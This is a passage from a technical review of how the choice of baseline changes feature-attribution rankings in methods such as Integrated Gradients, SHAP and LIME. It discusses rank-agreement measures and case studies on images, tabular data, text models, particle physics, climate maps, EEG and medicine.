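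Spearman's correlation can also be low when the top features haven't changed. If the top three of 20 features keep their places and the other 17 reverse their order, the correlation is −0.23 and the top-3 overlap is 1. If those 17 features all have attributions below a thousandth of the largest, their order doesn't matter in practice. Rank correlations depend only on position, so a swap between two negligible features counts as much as a swap between two large ones the same number of places apart.

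Top-k overlap is the more relevant score for people who act on a short list of features. But a tiny change in the attributions can swap the features ranked k and k + 1, which changes which features make the list. Printing the attributions next to the ranks shows whether this has happened.

### Signs and shared zeros

Ranking by signed instead of absolute attribution changes Spearman's correlation in the six-feature example from −0.26 to 0.09. The top-3 overlap is 1/3 either way, but the shared feature is feature 4 in the signed lists and feature 5 in the absolute lists. The difference is much larger in the four-input sum that Geada and colleagues explained using two backgrounds, where the signed rankings have a correlation of 1 and the absolute rankings −1.

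Absolute values also cause trouble when many attributions are zero. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, examined a report that Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits barely changed when researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. The evidence included Spearman correlations close to 1 between absolute attributions. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so with a black baseline they get zero from any network. In absolute terms these zeros are all at the bottom of both lists, which makes the lists look alike whatever happens to the other pixels. If a fraction f of a long list is zero in both rankings and the rest is unrelated, Spearman's correlation with tied ranks averaged is about

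$$\rho \approx \frac{3f}{1 + f + f^2}$$

When features are ranked by absolute attribution, the zeros tie at the bottom of the list. If two rankings share the same zeros but order the other entries independently, their expected Spearman correlation is 0.86 when half the entries are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. With signed attributions, the zeros fall in the middle of the list instead, and Sundararajan and Taly found that the correlation dropped to 0.

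Features with zero attribution can also raise the correlation between two rankings when the network stays fixed and the baseline changes. The corners of a digit image are black in the original, in a black baseline and in a blurred copy used as a baseline, so their attributions are zero with either baseline. A high correlation between the two rankings may reflect little more than these corners. In tabular data, features that the model ignores have the same effect.

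Sundararajan and Taly's remedy was to rank only the pixels that differ from the baseline. When comparing two baselines, the equivalent is to leave out features that get zero attribution under both. A feature that matches only one baseline should stay in, because the change in its attribution from zero is part of the effect being measured.

### Ties

Exact ties are mostly between features with zero attribution, and software often breaks them by column order. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that a fixed rule like this inflates the measured similarity between two rankings, because tied items end up in the same order in both. Breaking ties at random avoids the inflation but adds noise.

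Suppose a model uses only 5 of its 20 features, and changing the baseline reverses the order of those five. The other 15 have zero attribution under both baselines. If these ties are broken by column order, Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.97. Giving all 15 the same average rank lowers it only to 0.95. The correlation among the five used features is −1, so the shared zeros need to be removed even with a good tie rule.

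Statisticians have two standard ways to handle the ties that remain. The first averages the score over every possible way of breaking the ties, and suits comparisons against a reference ranking. The second corrects the score for the information lost to ties, and suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference. Most comparisons between baselines call for the second, unless the analyst has a reason to treat one baseline as the standard. Corsi and Urbano derive both versions for rank-biased overlap. For Kendall's correlation, the two versions are τ-a and τ-b.

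### Pixels or regions

A single pixel is rarely a meaningful reason for a classification, and a change of baseline can shift attribution between neighbouring pixels without changing which object receives the most. Suppose region A has two pixels with attributions of 0.6 and 0.1, and region B has two with 0.3 and 0. If a new baseline swaps the values within each region, both of the top two pixels change. The region totals are still 0.7 and 0.3, so A ranks first under both baselines.

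Krishna and colleagues consider top-k measures semantically meaningless for individual pixels, so they apply them only to superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They report a rank correlation of 0.90 between two methods on superpixels and 0.001 between two other methods on pixels. Because the two correlations come from different pairs of methods, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to grouping pixels. A fair test would compute both correlations from the same pair of attribution maps.

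Grouping also matters for tabular data. Analysts often replace a categorical variable such as occupation with a yes-or-no column for each category, which splits its attribution over many columns. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* treats each original variable as one feature, so occupation has a single rank. If an analyst adds up the columns' attributions, positive and negative values can cancel, as they can between an image's colour channels.

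### The choice of k

In the six-feature example, the overlap is 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1 as k goes from 1 to 6, so the measured agreement depends heavily on k. An author who reported only the top four features could claim 75% agreement, slightly above the 67% expected by chance, even though the two lists have no top-two features in common.

When k is large relative to d, two top-k sets cannot differ much. Krishna and colleagues use k = 5 for a dataset with seven features. Two sets of five out of seven must share at least three features, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and it averages 0.71 for random sets. Kuncheva shows that the Jaccard similarity of random lists also rises with k.

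Counting how often the top-k set changes at all can give the opposite trend, because a larger set has more members that could drop out. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that, for one neural network trained on German credit data, repeated SHAP runs gave different top-2 sets in 14.3% of comparisons and different top-5 sets in 45.7%, averaged over four ways of sampling the background. These are changes between runs of the same method, but a count of set changes between baselines would depend on k for the same reason.

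### Averaging over inputs

With many inputs, an analyst can average the attributions and rank the features once per baseline, or rank the features for each input and average the agreement scores. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) uses the first method, averaging attributions over 5,000 simulated particle collisions before comparing the top five features under three baselines. It compares the lists directly, without computing an agreement score.

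Averaging absolute attributions across inputs before ranking the features can hide every change in the individual inputs' rankings. Suppose that, with one baseline, features a and b have absolute attributions of 3 and 1 for one input, and 1 and 2 for another. With a second baseline, the two inputs exchange these values. The top feature changes for both inputs, yet the averages are 2 for a and 1.5 for b with both baselines. Averaging can also change the overall ranking when no input's ranking changes. For example, b can overtake a in the average if one baseline gives b a very large attribution for a single input.

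A claim about individual explanations needs a ranking for each input. One compromise is to rank the features for each input and then average the ranks. *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings*, by Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, studies changes to the training data and proves that Spearman's correlation is the natural stability measure for lists combined in this way.

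Even an average of per-input scores can hide how the change varies across inputs. A mean top-3 overlap of 2/3 could mean that every input lost one of its top three features, or that a third of the inputs lost all three and the rest lost none.

### What a comparison should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. For a comparison between baselines, the minimum would be:

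- the method, the model output it explains, and both baselines in full, in the units the model receives (for a background distribution, also its size and how the analyst chose its members);
- the number of features d, any grouping, the use of signed or absolute values, and the rule for ties;
- top-k overlap at the k that readers will see and at neighbouring values, each next to its chance level k/d, with the number of shared features that change sign;
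- a rank correlation that leaves out features with zero attribution from both baselines, and the number left out;
- the share of inputs whose top feature changes and the share whose top-k set changes, as well as the averages;
- the same scores for repeated runs with one baseline, if the computation involves sampling;
- the attributions and ranks of the leading features under each baseline.

For the last item, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses a format that would also work well for comparing baselines. For a single loan applicant, it lists each feature's median attribution, its range of ranks over five runs, and the number of runs in which it reached the top three. With baselines instead of runs, feature 5 in the linear example would have a rank range of 2–3 and be in the top three under both baselines. Feature 2 would have a range of 1–6.

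## Controlled comparisons of rankings on benchmark models

An experiment can isolate the effect of the baseline by changing only the baseline, keeping the model, input and attribution method fixed, and comparing the rankings. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) did this with photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured how many of the top features stayed the same. Other comparisons on standard datasets mostly measure how much a model's output or accuracy changes when the experimenter removes the features that each baseline ranks highest. This tests how useful each ranking is, but two equally useful rankings can have little in common.

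### Fill colours for image patches

Jain and colleagues used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which scores the regions of an image by switching them on and off. Their regions were patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 of them. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches painted over in one flat colour, and records the model's score for the class it originally predicted. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

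$$\text{score} \approx c + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

Here sᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is painted over. The coefficient βᵢ is the patch's attribution. The fill colour is the attribution baseline because it represents an absent patch.

Jain and colleagues used the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. For 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, they found the top k patches with each colour and calculated the Jaccard similarity for all 28 pairs of colours. They compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens.

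For ResNet-50, explanations made with different fill colours were almost as inconsistent as random ones. Jain and colleagues plot the agreement as curves over k without listing values, but two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 would share about two patches, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. The top 20 patches with a black fill would usually be almost unrelated to the top 20 with a white fill.

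A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so it processes a painted patch as part of the image. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image blacked out, its new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. If LIME paints over each patch with a probability of one half, a typical altered copy is missing about 98 of the 196 patches, twice that share. The linear formula is then fitted largely to the network's reactions to painted squares. The defence that rankings from different baselines answer different questions is weak here, because someone who wants to know which parts of a flatworm matter is not trying to learn how the network reacts to magenta squares.

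With ViT-S, the experimenter can drop a patch's token and run the network on the rest. The rankings then agree perfectly across colours, but only because the calculation uses no colour. Dropping tokens removes an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same under another definition of absence. Painting over the pixels for both networks is the fairer test of the architecture, and Jain and colleagues also plotted the agreement for ViT-S this way. In their separate tests of predictions, painting patches black changed ViT-S's predictions much less than ResNet-50's, and dropping tokens changed them even less.

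The ResNet-50 result may overstate how much the choice of fill matters in ordinary use, because all eight colours are at the extremes of the range. Jain and colleagues also tested milder fills, but only for their effect on predictions. The dataset's mean colour disrupted predictions about as much as black did, while blurring disrupted them less. They don't report top-k agreement between milder fills such as these.

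Sampling error also contributes, because LIME estimates 196 coefficients from 1,000 random copies. Two runs with the same colour would not produce identical lists unless they used the same random patterns. Jain and colleagues do not say whether all eight colours shared the same patterns, and they report no same-colour repeats for comparison. They calculated their confidence interval using the 28 pairs of colours as the sample, but the pairs are not independent because each colour appears in seven of them.

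Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions were much steadier when they removed patches in the same way. Because this training used only black fills, it gives an analyst a good reason to prefer a black fill for that network, but no reason to expect black and yellow fills to produce the same ranking.

Researchers often cite *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* as evidence that the baseline matters for Integrated Gradients on images. Its attribution maps look different across baselines, but they cover only four photographs. Its numerical comparison, described in the article as limited, is a set of deletion-type tests on 1,000 images. The article reports no top-k overlap or rank correlation.

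Those scores would need a suitable reference level if they were computed for pixels, and zero may be too low. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the pixels that matched the black baseline, the rank correlation between maps from a trained network and a randomised one still levelled off at about 0.42. This is probably because every attribution includes the pixel's distance from the baseline, which is the same for both networks. Two baselines that are about equally far from most pixels could produce similar rankings for the same reason.

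### Concepts in place of pixels

Some methods attribute the output to concepts, such as stripes or grass, rather than individual pixels. In *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), the user supplies example pictures of a concept, and the method identifies which of the network's internal feature maps respond to it. A feature map is a grid that records where in the image one filter responds. The method then runs Integrated Gradients from a baseline of all-zero feature maps to the image's own. It weights the attributions by how closely each map matches the concept and how clearly the concept appears at each location, then sums them to get one number per concept for each image.

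De Santis and colleagues include a test of other baselines. With scores of this kind, a rank correlation computed over images measures whether the images in which stripes matter most under one baseline are also the ones in which stripes matter most under another. It does not measure whether stripes remain the top concept in any of them, as an invented example shows:

| Image | Stripes, baseline 1 | Grass, baseline 1 | Stripes, baseline 2 | Grass, baseline 2 |
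|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Ranking the images by either concept's score gives the order 1, 2, 3 under both baselines, so both correlations are 1. Yet the top concept in every image changes from stripes to grass when the baseline changes. The scores are even less informative about pixels, because the method sums over all locations before ranking.

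The method's design also limits how much the baseline can affect the result. The weights for maps and locations come from the image and the example pictures, so they don't depend on the baseline. After running Integrated Gradients, the method discards negative attributions and rescales the rest. For the class whose score rises most above its baseline value, the rescaled attributions always add up to 1. A new baseline that doubled every attribution for every class would therefore not change the result. High agreement between baselines would be partly due to these steps.

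*Best of both worlds* also scores concepts, and it compares two kinds of baseline. The uninformative kind includes a black image and an input that leaves the network undecided. The informative kind keeps everything about the input except the concept in question. For the last layer of a two-class network, the paper's formulas make it possible to compare the two by hand. Let a be the layer's activations for the input, v a direction of length 1 that points towards the concept, w the layer's weights, b its constant term and σ the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. With a baseline that gives both classes a probability of 0.5, the concept's score is

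$$\left(\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot a+b)-0.5\bigr)$$

The informative baseline moves the activations a distance λ away from the concept, to a − λv. The score is then simply the resulting fall in the output:

$$\sigma(w\cdot a+b)-\sigma\bigl(w\cdot(a-\lambda v)+b\bigr)$$

In the formula for the undecided baseline, the input appears only in the second factor, which is the same for all concepts. The order of the concepts by absolute score is therefore the same for every input, and depends only on the network. With the informative baseline, the order can differ between inputs.

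The two baselines can also produce different rankings for a single input. Suppose that w has length 2, w·a + b is 3 and λ is 2. Concept A supports the class, with v·w = 1.5, and concept B counts against it, with v·w = −1.6. With the undecided baseline, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.29, so B ranks first. B's score is positive because the input contains less of B than the baseline does, which raises the output. With the informative baseline, A scores 0.45 and B scores −0.05, so A ranks far ahead. B scores near zero because the output is already 0.95 and removing more of B can hardly raise it. The informative baseline also differs from concept to concept, so its ranking does not compare the input with any single reference.

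*Best of both worlds* compares a black baseline with an informative one on data for which the right answer is known. One dataset contains images of red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. One network learns to identify the orientation and another the colour, so a good method should give the colour concept a high score in the colour network and a low one in the orientation network. The paper measures the gap between these two scores for each baseline. It does the same with photographs of objects pasted onto background scenes, where one network identifies the object and another the scene. It concludes that the best baseline will differ between applications. A large gap shows that a baseline separates concepts the network uses from those it doesn't, but two baselines with equally large gaps could still rank the used concepts differently.

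### Tabular data

Haug and colleagues carried out a broader comparison, with five datasets, four attribution methods and six kinds of baseline. The baselines were constant, maximum-distance, blurred, Gaussian, uniform and expectation, the last of which comes from a sample of the training data. The datasets differ a great deal in size:

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | 10% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
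| Human Activity Recognition | Identify one of six activities from motion sensors | 10,299 | 561 | 56 |
| Fraud Detection | Separate fraudulent from genuine card payments | 50,000 | 30 | 3 |
| Communities | Separate places with high and low violent crime | 1,993 | 100 | 10 |
| Spambase | Separate spam from genuine email | 4,601 | 57 | 6 |
| COMPAS | Predict reoffending by defendants | 7,214 | 11 | 1 |

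Haug and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each dataset. They chose a shallow network because deep ones tend to dampen noise in the input, which would have hidden some of the effect they wanted to measure. They explained the network with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, the last two of which pass differences from a reference back through the network's layers. They also explained a support vector machine with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on samples of feature combinations.

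For each baseline, the researchers replaced the top K percent of features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score fell. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). A steep fall means that the classifier depends on the top-ranked features.

All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best everywhere. The constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines were usually competitive, while the maximum-distance and uniform baselines often did little or no better than a random control. All the baselines did equally well on Fraud Detection, but Haug and colleagues advise caution about that result because 99.8% of the records belong to one class. KernelSHAP did worse on the datasets with many features, whichever baseline it used, because the number of feature combinations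 grows exponentially and the researchers could not increase the number of samples to match.

Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions become more useful as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data. A uniform draw can produce values that no real record would have, and the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier. In a linear model, where φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), uniform baselines can also rank a feature first only because its range is long. For example, two standardised features might both have weights of 1, with feature a ranging from −1 to 2 and feature b ranging from −0.3 to 40 because of a few extreme records. An input has a = 1 and b = 0, which is an ordinary value for b. From a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 1 and 0, so a ranks first. Averaged over uniform baselines, which are centred on 0.5 and 19.85, the attributions are 0.5 and −19.85, so b ranks first.

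This would also explain a discrepancy that Haug and colleagues point out. The uniform baseline did well in the image tests in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* but badly on their tabular data. All pixels have the same range, so a uniform baseline doesn't favour any of them in this way.

Their explanation fits the Gaussian baseline's success less well. They reason that many natural quantities follow a normal distribution, so Gaussian noise should resemble the data. But this baseline adds noise to the input's values, so it resembles points near the input more than the data as a whole. In a linear model, a baseline of xᵢ + εᵢ gives feature i an attribution of −wᵢεᵢ, which doesn't depend on the input's value. If the noise has the same spread for every feature, the ranking follows the size of the weights, with some random variation. Such a ranking can do well in a test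 based on F1, because masking features with large weights hurts a classifier's performance on inputs in general. But it would be a poor way to explain to an applicant what was unusual about their case.

Some of the agreement between the four competitive baselines is unsurprising, because three of them may have been close to the same point. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so a constant baseline of zero is also the mean, and an expectation baseline will be close to it. The blurred baseline, which they computed over 1,000 random orderings of the columns, gave almost the same results as the constant baseline. Their explanation is that heavy blurring flattens the values towards a constant.

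The F1 curves do not show how much the rankings overlap. If two features carry equal weight in a model and two baselines each rank a different one first, masking either feature lowers accuracy by the same amount. The curves then coincide at K = 1 even though the top-1 overlap is zero. The equal results on Fraud Detection could therefore come from six identical rankings or from six quite different ones. Conversely, two lists that share nine of their top ten features can have very different curves if the classifier relies heavily on a feature that only one of them includes.

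### Zero, mask, padding and mean baselines for text

Language models work on tokens (words or parts of words), and several embeddings could represent a missing token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on BERTAgent, a version of the RoBERTa language model that scores a text for agency, or how far it expresses the pursuit of goals. The baselines replaced the embedding of every ordinary token with zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token (which fills up short inputs), or the mean of all the model's token embeddings. They left the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged, so the attributions of those tokens were always zero.

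The researchers ran Integrated Gradients with 300 steps on 4,735 short texts from four collections, including tweets about Covid-19 and sentences from film reviews. They judged each baseline by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are similar to the deletion and insertion scores. Comprehensiveness is the change in output after removing the top-ranked words (higher is better), and sufficiency is the change after keeping only those words (lower is better). They also recorded the model's output for the baseline itself, which is ideally near zero, and the numerical error in completeness.

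| Baseline | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Output for the baseline | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Among the best | Closest to zero at most text lengths | Small |
| Mask | Worst on both | Steady, but further from zero | Smallest |
| Padding | Among the best | High for long texts | Large |
| Mean | Among the best | Highest | Large |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed little between baselines, and Aghababaei and colleagues describe the dependence as weak. But the mask baseline's results were consistently poorer, and the differences were statistically significant. The mask baseline also had the smallest numerical error, so a more accurately computed attribution is not necessarily more useful. The researchers chose the zero baseline, and three psychologists then assessed the highlighted words for that baseline only.

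This is much milder than what Haug and colleagues found on tabular data, but the result concerns one model and one kind of judgement. Like the F1 test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can miss changes in which words rank highest. In a sentence with several words about effort and success, different baselines could pick out different ones and get nearly equal scores. Top-k overlap on the same 4,735 texts would measure these changes directly, with no extra runs of the model.

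Other recent work on language models varies the replacement value, not the attribution baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), for example, swapped zeros for padding tokens in a deletion-type test and found that the order of the attribution methods held on LLaMA and Qwen models. Such experiments can still show how a model reacts to a candidate baseline. In *OmniTrace* (2026), replacing a random passage of text with mean embeddings lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was replaced, compared with 0.03 for blank tokens. The first drop makes each token of the response about 5.5 times less likely on average, and the second makes it about 3% less likely. For video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

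A passage of identical mean embeddings is evidently a very unusual input for those models, yet the mean baseline did as well as any other for BERTAgent. This suggests that an unusual baseline can still produce a useful ranking, although the models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

### The mask token as a trained state of absence

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the way to settle what "absent" means is to teach it to the model. They define the attribution of token i as the fall in the output's score when a baseline token replaces it:

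$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

Here ℓ_y is the model's score for output token y, and x∖i is the text with token i replaced. According to the paper, this number is meaningful only if the model has learned to handle texts like x∖i. Otherwise, it partly measures how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar text. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all fail this condition if the model wasn't trained on them.

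Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion language model, trained to fill in missing tokens. During training, a mask token replaces each token with probability t, which varies from 0 (complete text) to 1 (every token masked). The model therefore trains on texts with any share of their tokens missing, and learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Most large language models are autoregressive. They learn to predict the next token from the complete text before it, so their training gives them no token that means "absent".

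On this argument, whether a mask token is a suitable baseline depends on how the model was trained. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, turning "He is a green hand" into the same sentence with a gap, and describes this as avoiding out-of-distribution artefacts. That is plausible for a model that learned to fill gaps, but if the model has never seen the token, its embedding is another arbitrary vector.

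In the BERTAgent results, the mask baseline came last, even though RoBERTa also learned by filling in masked words. This doesn't clearly refute the case for a trained mask, because RoBERTa's training hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text, far fewer than in a sentence made up entirely of masks. The methods also differ, since Madsen and colleagues replace whole tokens, whereas Integrated Gradients passes through points between a word's embedding and the mask's embedding. Those points don't correspond to any token, and training on masked text doesn't prepare a model for them. A trained mask is therefore a better justified baseline for removing tokens than for Integrated Gradients.

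Madsen and colleagues argue for a model they built, and their argument is mainly one of principle. A straightforward test would be to rank the input tokens of Steerling-8B using the mask, zeros and the mean embedding as baselines, then do the same for an autoregressive model of similar size. If they are right, the unfamiliar baselines will distort the ranking, but they don't estimate how many of the top tokens would change.

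Even with a trained mask, the ranking can depend on the attribution method. Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "boring", and either one is enough to raise the model's score for "negative" by 1. A third word, "long", independently adds 0.1. Masking only "dull" or only "boring" doesn't change the score, because the other word is still there. Removing one token at a time therefore gives "dull", "boring" and "long" attributions of 0, 0 and 0.1, so "long" ranks first. Shapley values computed with the same mask are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so "long" ranks last.

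## Applied studies in physics, climate science and medicine

Researchers who use attribution methods in their own field often know which features should matter. Physicists know which quantities distinguish a rare type of particle collision from ordinary ones, and doctors can mark the diseased part of a scan. They can check a ranking against this knowledge, a check that most benchmark studies lack. But when a ranking looks wrong, the cause could be either the baseline or the model.

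### Three baselines in a particle search

Bardhan and colleagues simulated a search for a hypothetical heavy quark at the Large Hadron Collider. The signal is a collision that produces a pair of these quarks, and the background is ten known processes that leave similar traces in the detector. They generated about a million collisions, described each by quantities such as momenta and the masses of jets (narrow sprays of particles), and trained a small neural network to separate signal from background. They then ran Integrated Gradients on 5,000 signal collisions with three baselines and averaged the attributions.

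The *blank* baseline sets every quantity to zero, which doesn't correspond to a physical collision. Zero also isn't always neutral. For an angle between −π and π, it is a particular direction. The *background* baseline uses about 200 background collisions, roughly 20 from each process, and gives every process equal weight. The *weighted background* baseline uses the same collisions but weights each process by its cross-section, a measure of how often it occurs, so that the mixture matches what the collider would produce.

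H_T, the sum of the momenta at right angles to the beam, ranked first under all three baselines, as expected, because the heavy quarks give signal collisions a much higher H_T than background collisions. Jet masses were in the top five under the blank and equally weighted baselines but ranked much lower under the weighted baseline, and their distributions barely differ between signal and background. The physicists also expected the momentum of the lepton (an electron or a similar particle) and the missing energy to rank high, but neither was at the top of the list under the blank baseline.

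A zero baseline could favour jet masses, as in this invented example. Suppose H_T is 2,500 in a signal collision and 800 in a typical background one, while a jet mass is 120 in the first and 110 in the second. Moving the baseline from zero to the background values reduces the difference between signal and baseline from 2,500 to 1,700 for H_T, and from 120 to 10 for the jet mass. In a linear model, the jet mass would lose over 90% of its attribution and H_T about a third.

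That doesn't explain why jet masses stayed in the top five under the equally weighted background. Perhaps some rare processes have unusual jet masses, which count fully in an equal average but hardly at all in a weighted one. The weighted baseline may also be less stable than one would expect from 200 collisions, because two of the ten processes make up the largest backgrounds and most of the weight could fall on about 40 collisions.

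To compare the lists, Bardhan and colleagues trained new networks on only the top k features from each. Until k reached about 15, networks trained on either background-baseline list were more accurate than those trained on the blank-baseline list. Accuracy levelled off at around 12 features for all three lists. Of the two background lists, the weighted one did slightly better than the equally weighted one. The choice of baseline therefore mattered most for short lists.

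However, retraining measures how much useful information the features contain, not how much the original network relied on them. If the original network used jet masses in combination with other quantities, a list that ranked jet masses high would describe the network correctly but still do worse in this test. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises a similar concern about a study of air pollution. In that study, a small subset of the inputs accounted for about 80% of the total attribution, and a network retrained on that subset forecast about as well as the original. But when inputs are correlated, a network can still forecast well without using the physically correct ones. Bardhan and colleagues also tried removing features from the original network but found no clear pattern, perhaps mainly because many of the features contain overlapping information.

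### One temperature map and four questions

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on simulated maps of annual surface temperature with 10,512 grid points each. From a single map, the network estimates the global mean temperature for that year, averaged over 80 simulations of the same climate. The averaging removes natural fluctuations that differ between simulations and leaves the effect of outside causes such as greenhouse gases. The network estimated 15.4°C from one simulated map of 2022, and the researchers explained this estimate using four baselines.

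| Baseline map | Question | Output for the baseline | Sum of attributions | Most prominent regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | What made 2022 warmer than that period? | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
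| Mean of 2070–2100 | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are prominent with the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 baselines but not with the zero baseline, while many parts of the deep tropics are prominent only with the zero baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues show these differences in maps but do not calculate a rank correlation or top-k overlap. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP produced almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this study. The researchers attribute the close match to the simple network and the nearly linear task.

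The two long-term comparisons highlight many of the same regions with opposite signs. A nearly linear model would produce this pattern if the regions that warmed most before 2022 also warm most afterwards. Each region's distance from the earlier baseline would then be roughly proportional to its distance from the later one, so the ranking by absolute attribution would stay the same and the ranking by signed attribution would reverse.

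When the baseline is 0°C, a physically plausible attribution map is weak evidence that the network has learned the physics, because the pattern can come from the distances to the baseline alone. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the tropical pattern as a sign that the network has learned how sunlight and the greenhouse effect store heat in the tropics and subtropics. But the hot tropics would also dominate the map for a model that simply averages all the grid points with equal weights, since each point's attribution would be proportional to its temperature.

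The comparison with 2025 is a better test. The simulated 2025 map has a strong pattern from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, which makes the eastern tropical Pacific very different from the 2022 map. The attributions there are small despite this large difference, which means that the network responds weakly to that region along the path. It should respond weakly, because the target excludes natural fluctuations.

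All four questions make sense, so climate science doesn't single out one baseline for this map. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier, because its classes already supply the comparison. The particle search makes this doubtful, because its network is a classifier and the physicists' choice of how to mix the background processes still changed the top five features. Known cross-sections helped them choose, since these determine how common each process is.

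### Agreement between EEG channel rankings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained networks to recognise major depression in two-second segments of 19-channel recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They ran Integrated Gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 test segments that the networks had correctly classified as positive. To rank the channels, they averaged the absolute attributions over time, then over each person's segments, and then over five cross-validation folds.

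The paper's description of its method names two baselines, a signal of zeros and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. Its results, however, refer to the zero baseline and "subject-specific local baselines", so it is unclear whether the reported comparison involves the Gaussian noise. The paper describes Kendall's correlation between the channel rankings as consistently high across folds. It describes the Jaccard similarity of the top one, three and five channels as varying little, which could mean that it was always high or always moderate. The paper plots both measures but doesn't state their values in the text. The 0.93 it does state is the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another method, Grad-CAM, not between two baselines.

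If the comparison was between zeros and Gaussian noise, high agreement would be unsurprising. Šarčević and Frid standardised every channel, so zero is each channel's mean and the noise is centred on it. In a linear model, the average size of a channel's attribution is the size of its weight multiplied by the signal's average distance from the baseline. For a standardised signal with a roughly normal distribution, that distance is about 0.80 when the baseline is zero and 1.13 when it is independent noise with the same spread. Switching from zeros to noise therefore raises every channel's score by about 41% and leaves the ranking unchanged. A baseline that differed between channels, such as a healthy person's recording, would be a harder test.

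The baseline may also affect the study's comparison of methods. DeepSHAP's channel ranking correlated at only 0.36 to 0.44 with the others. Šarčević and Frid suggest that this reflects the methods' different assumptions, but the baselines also differed. DeepSHAP used 40 random training segments as its background, while Integrated Gradients used artificial signals. Mamalakis and colleagues warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, because a difference between baselines can look like a difference between methods.

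The highest-ranked channels lay mainly over the right frontal, temporal and posterior regions. Šarčević and Frid find this broadly consistent with earlier EEG studies of depression, but they note that researchers have not agreed on a definitive EEG marker of the illness. Several different channel lists could therefore match some earlier finding, so the match is weak evidence for this list.

### Signs, zeros and biomarkers

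Medical knowledge often predicts a feature's direction as well as its importance. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region. If a larger volume indicates health, they want a positive attribution to mean health and a negative one to mean disease.

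A zero baseline can make a shrunken hippocampus count as evidence of health. Suppose a classifier's score for "healthy" rises by 1 for each cubic centimetre of hippocampal volume, and a patient's hippocampus measures 5 cubic centimetres when 6.5 would be borderline. The attribution is +5 with a zero baseline and −1.5 with the borderline value as the baseline. Morasso and colleagues therefore propose choosing a baseline on the classifier's decision boundary for each input, though they tested their algorithm for finding such baselines only on synthetic data.

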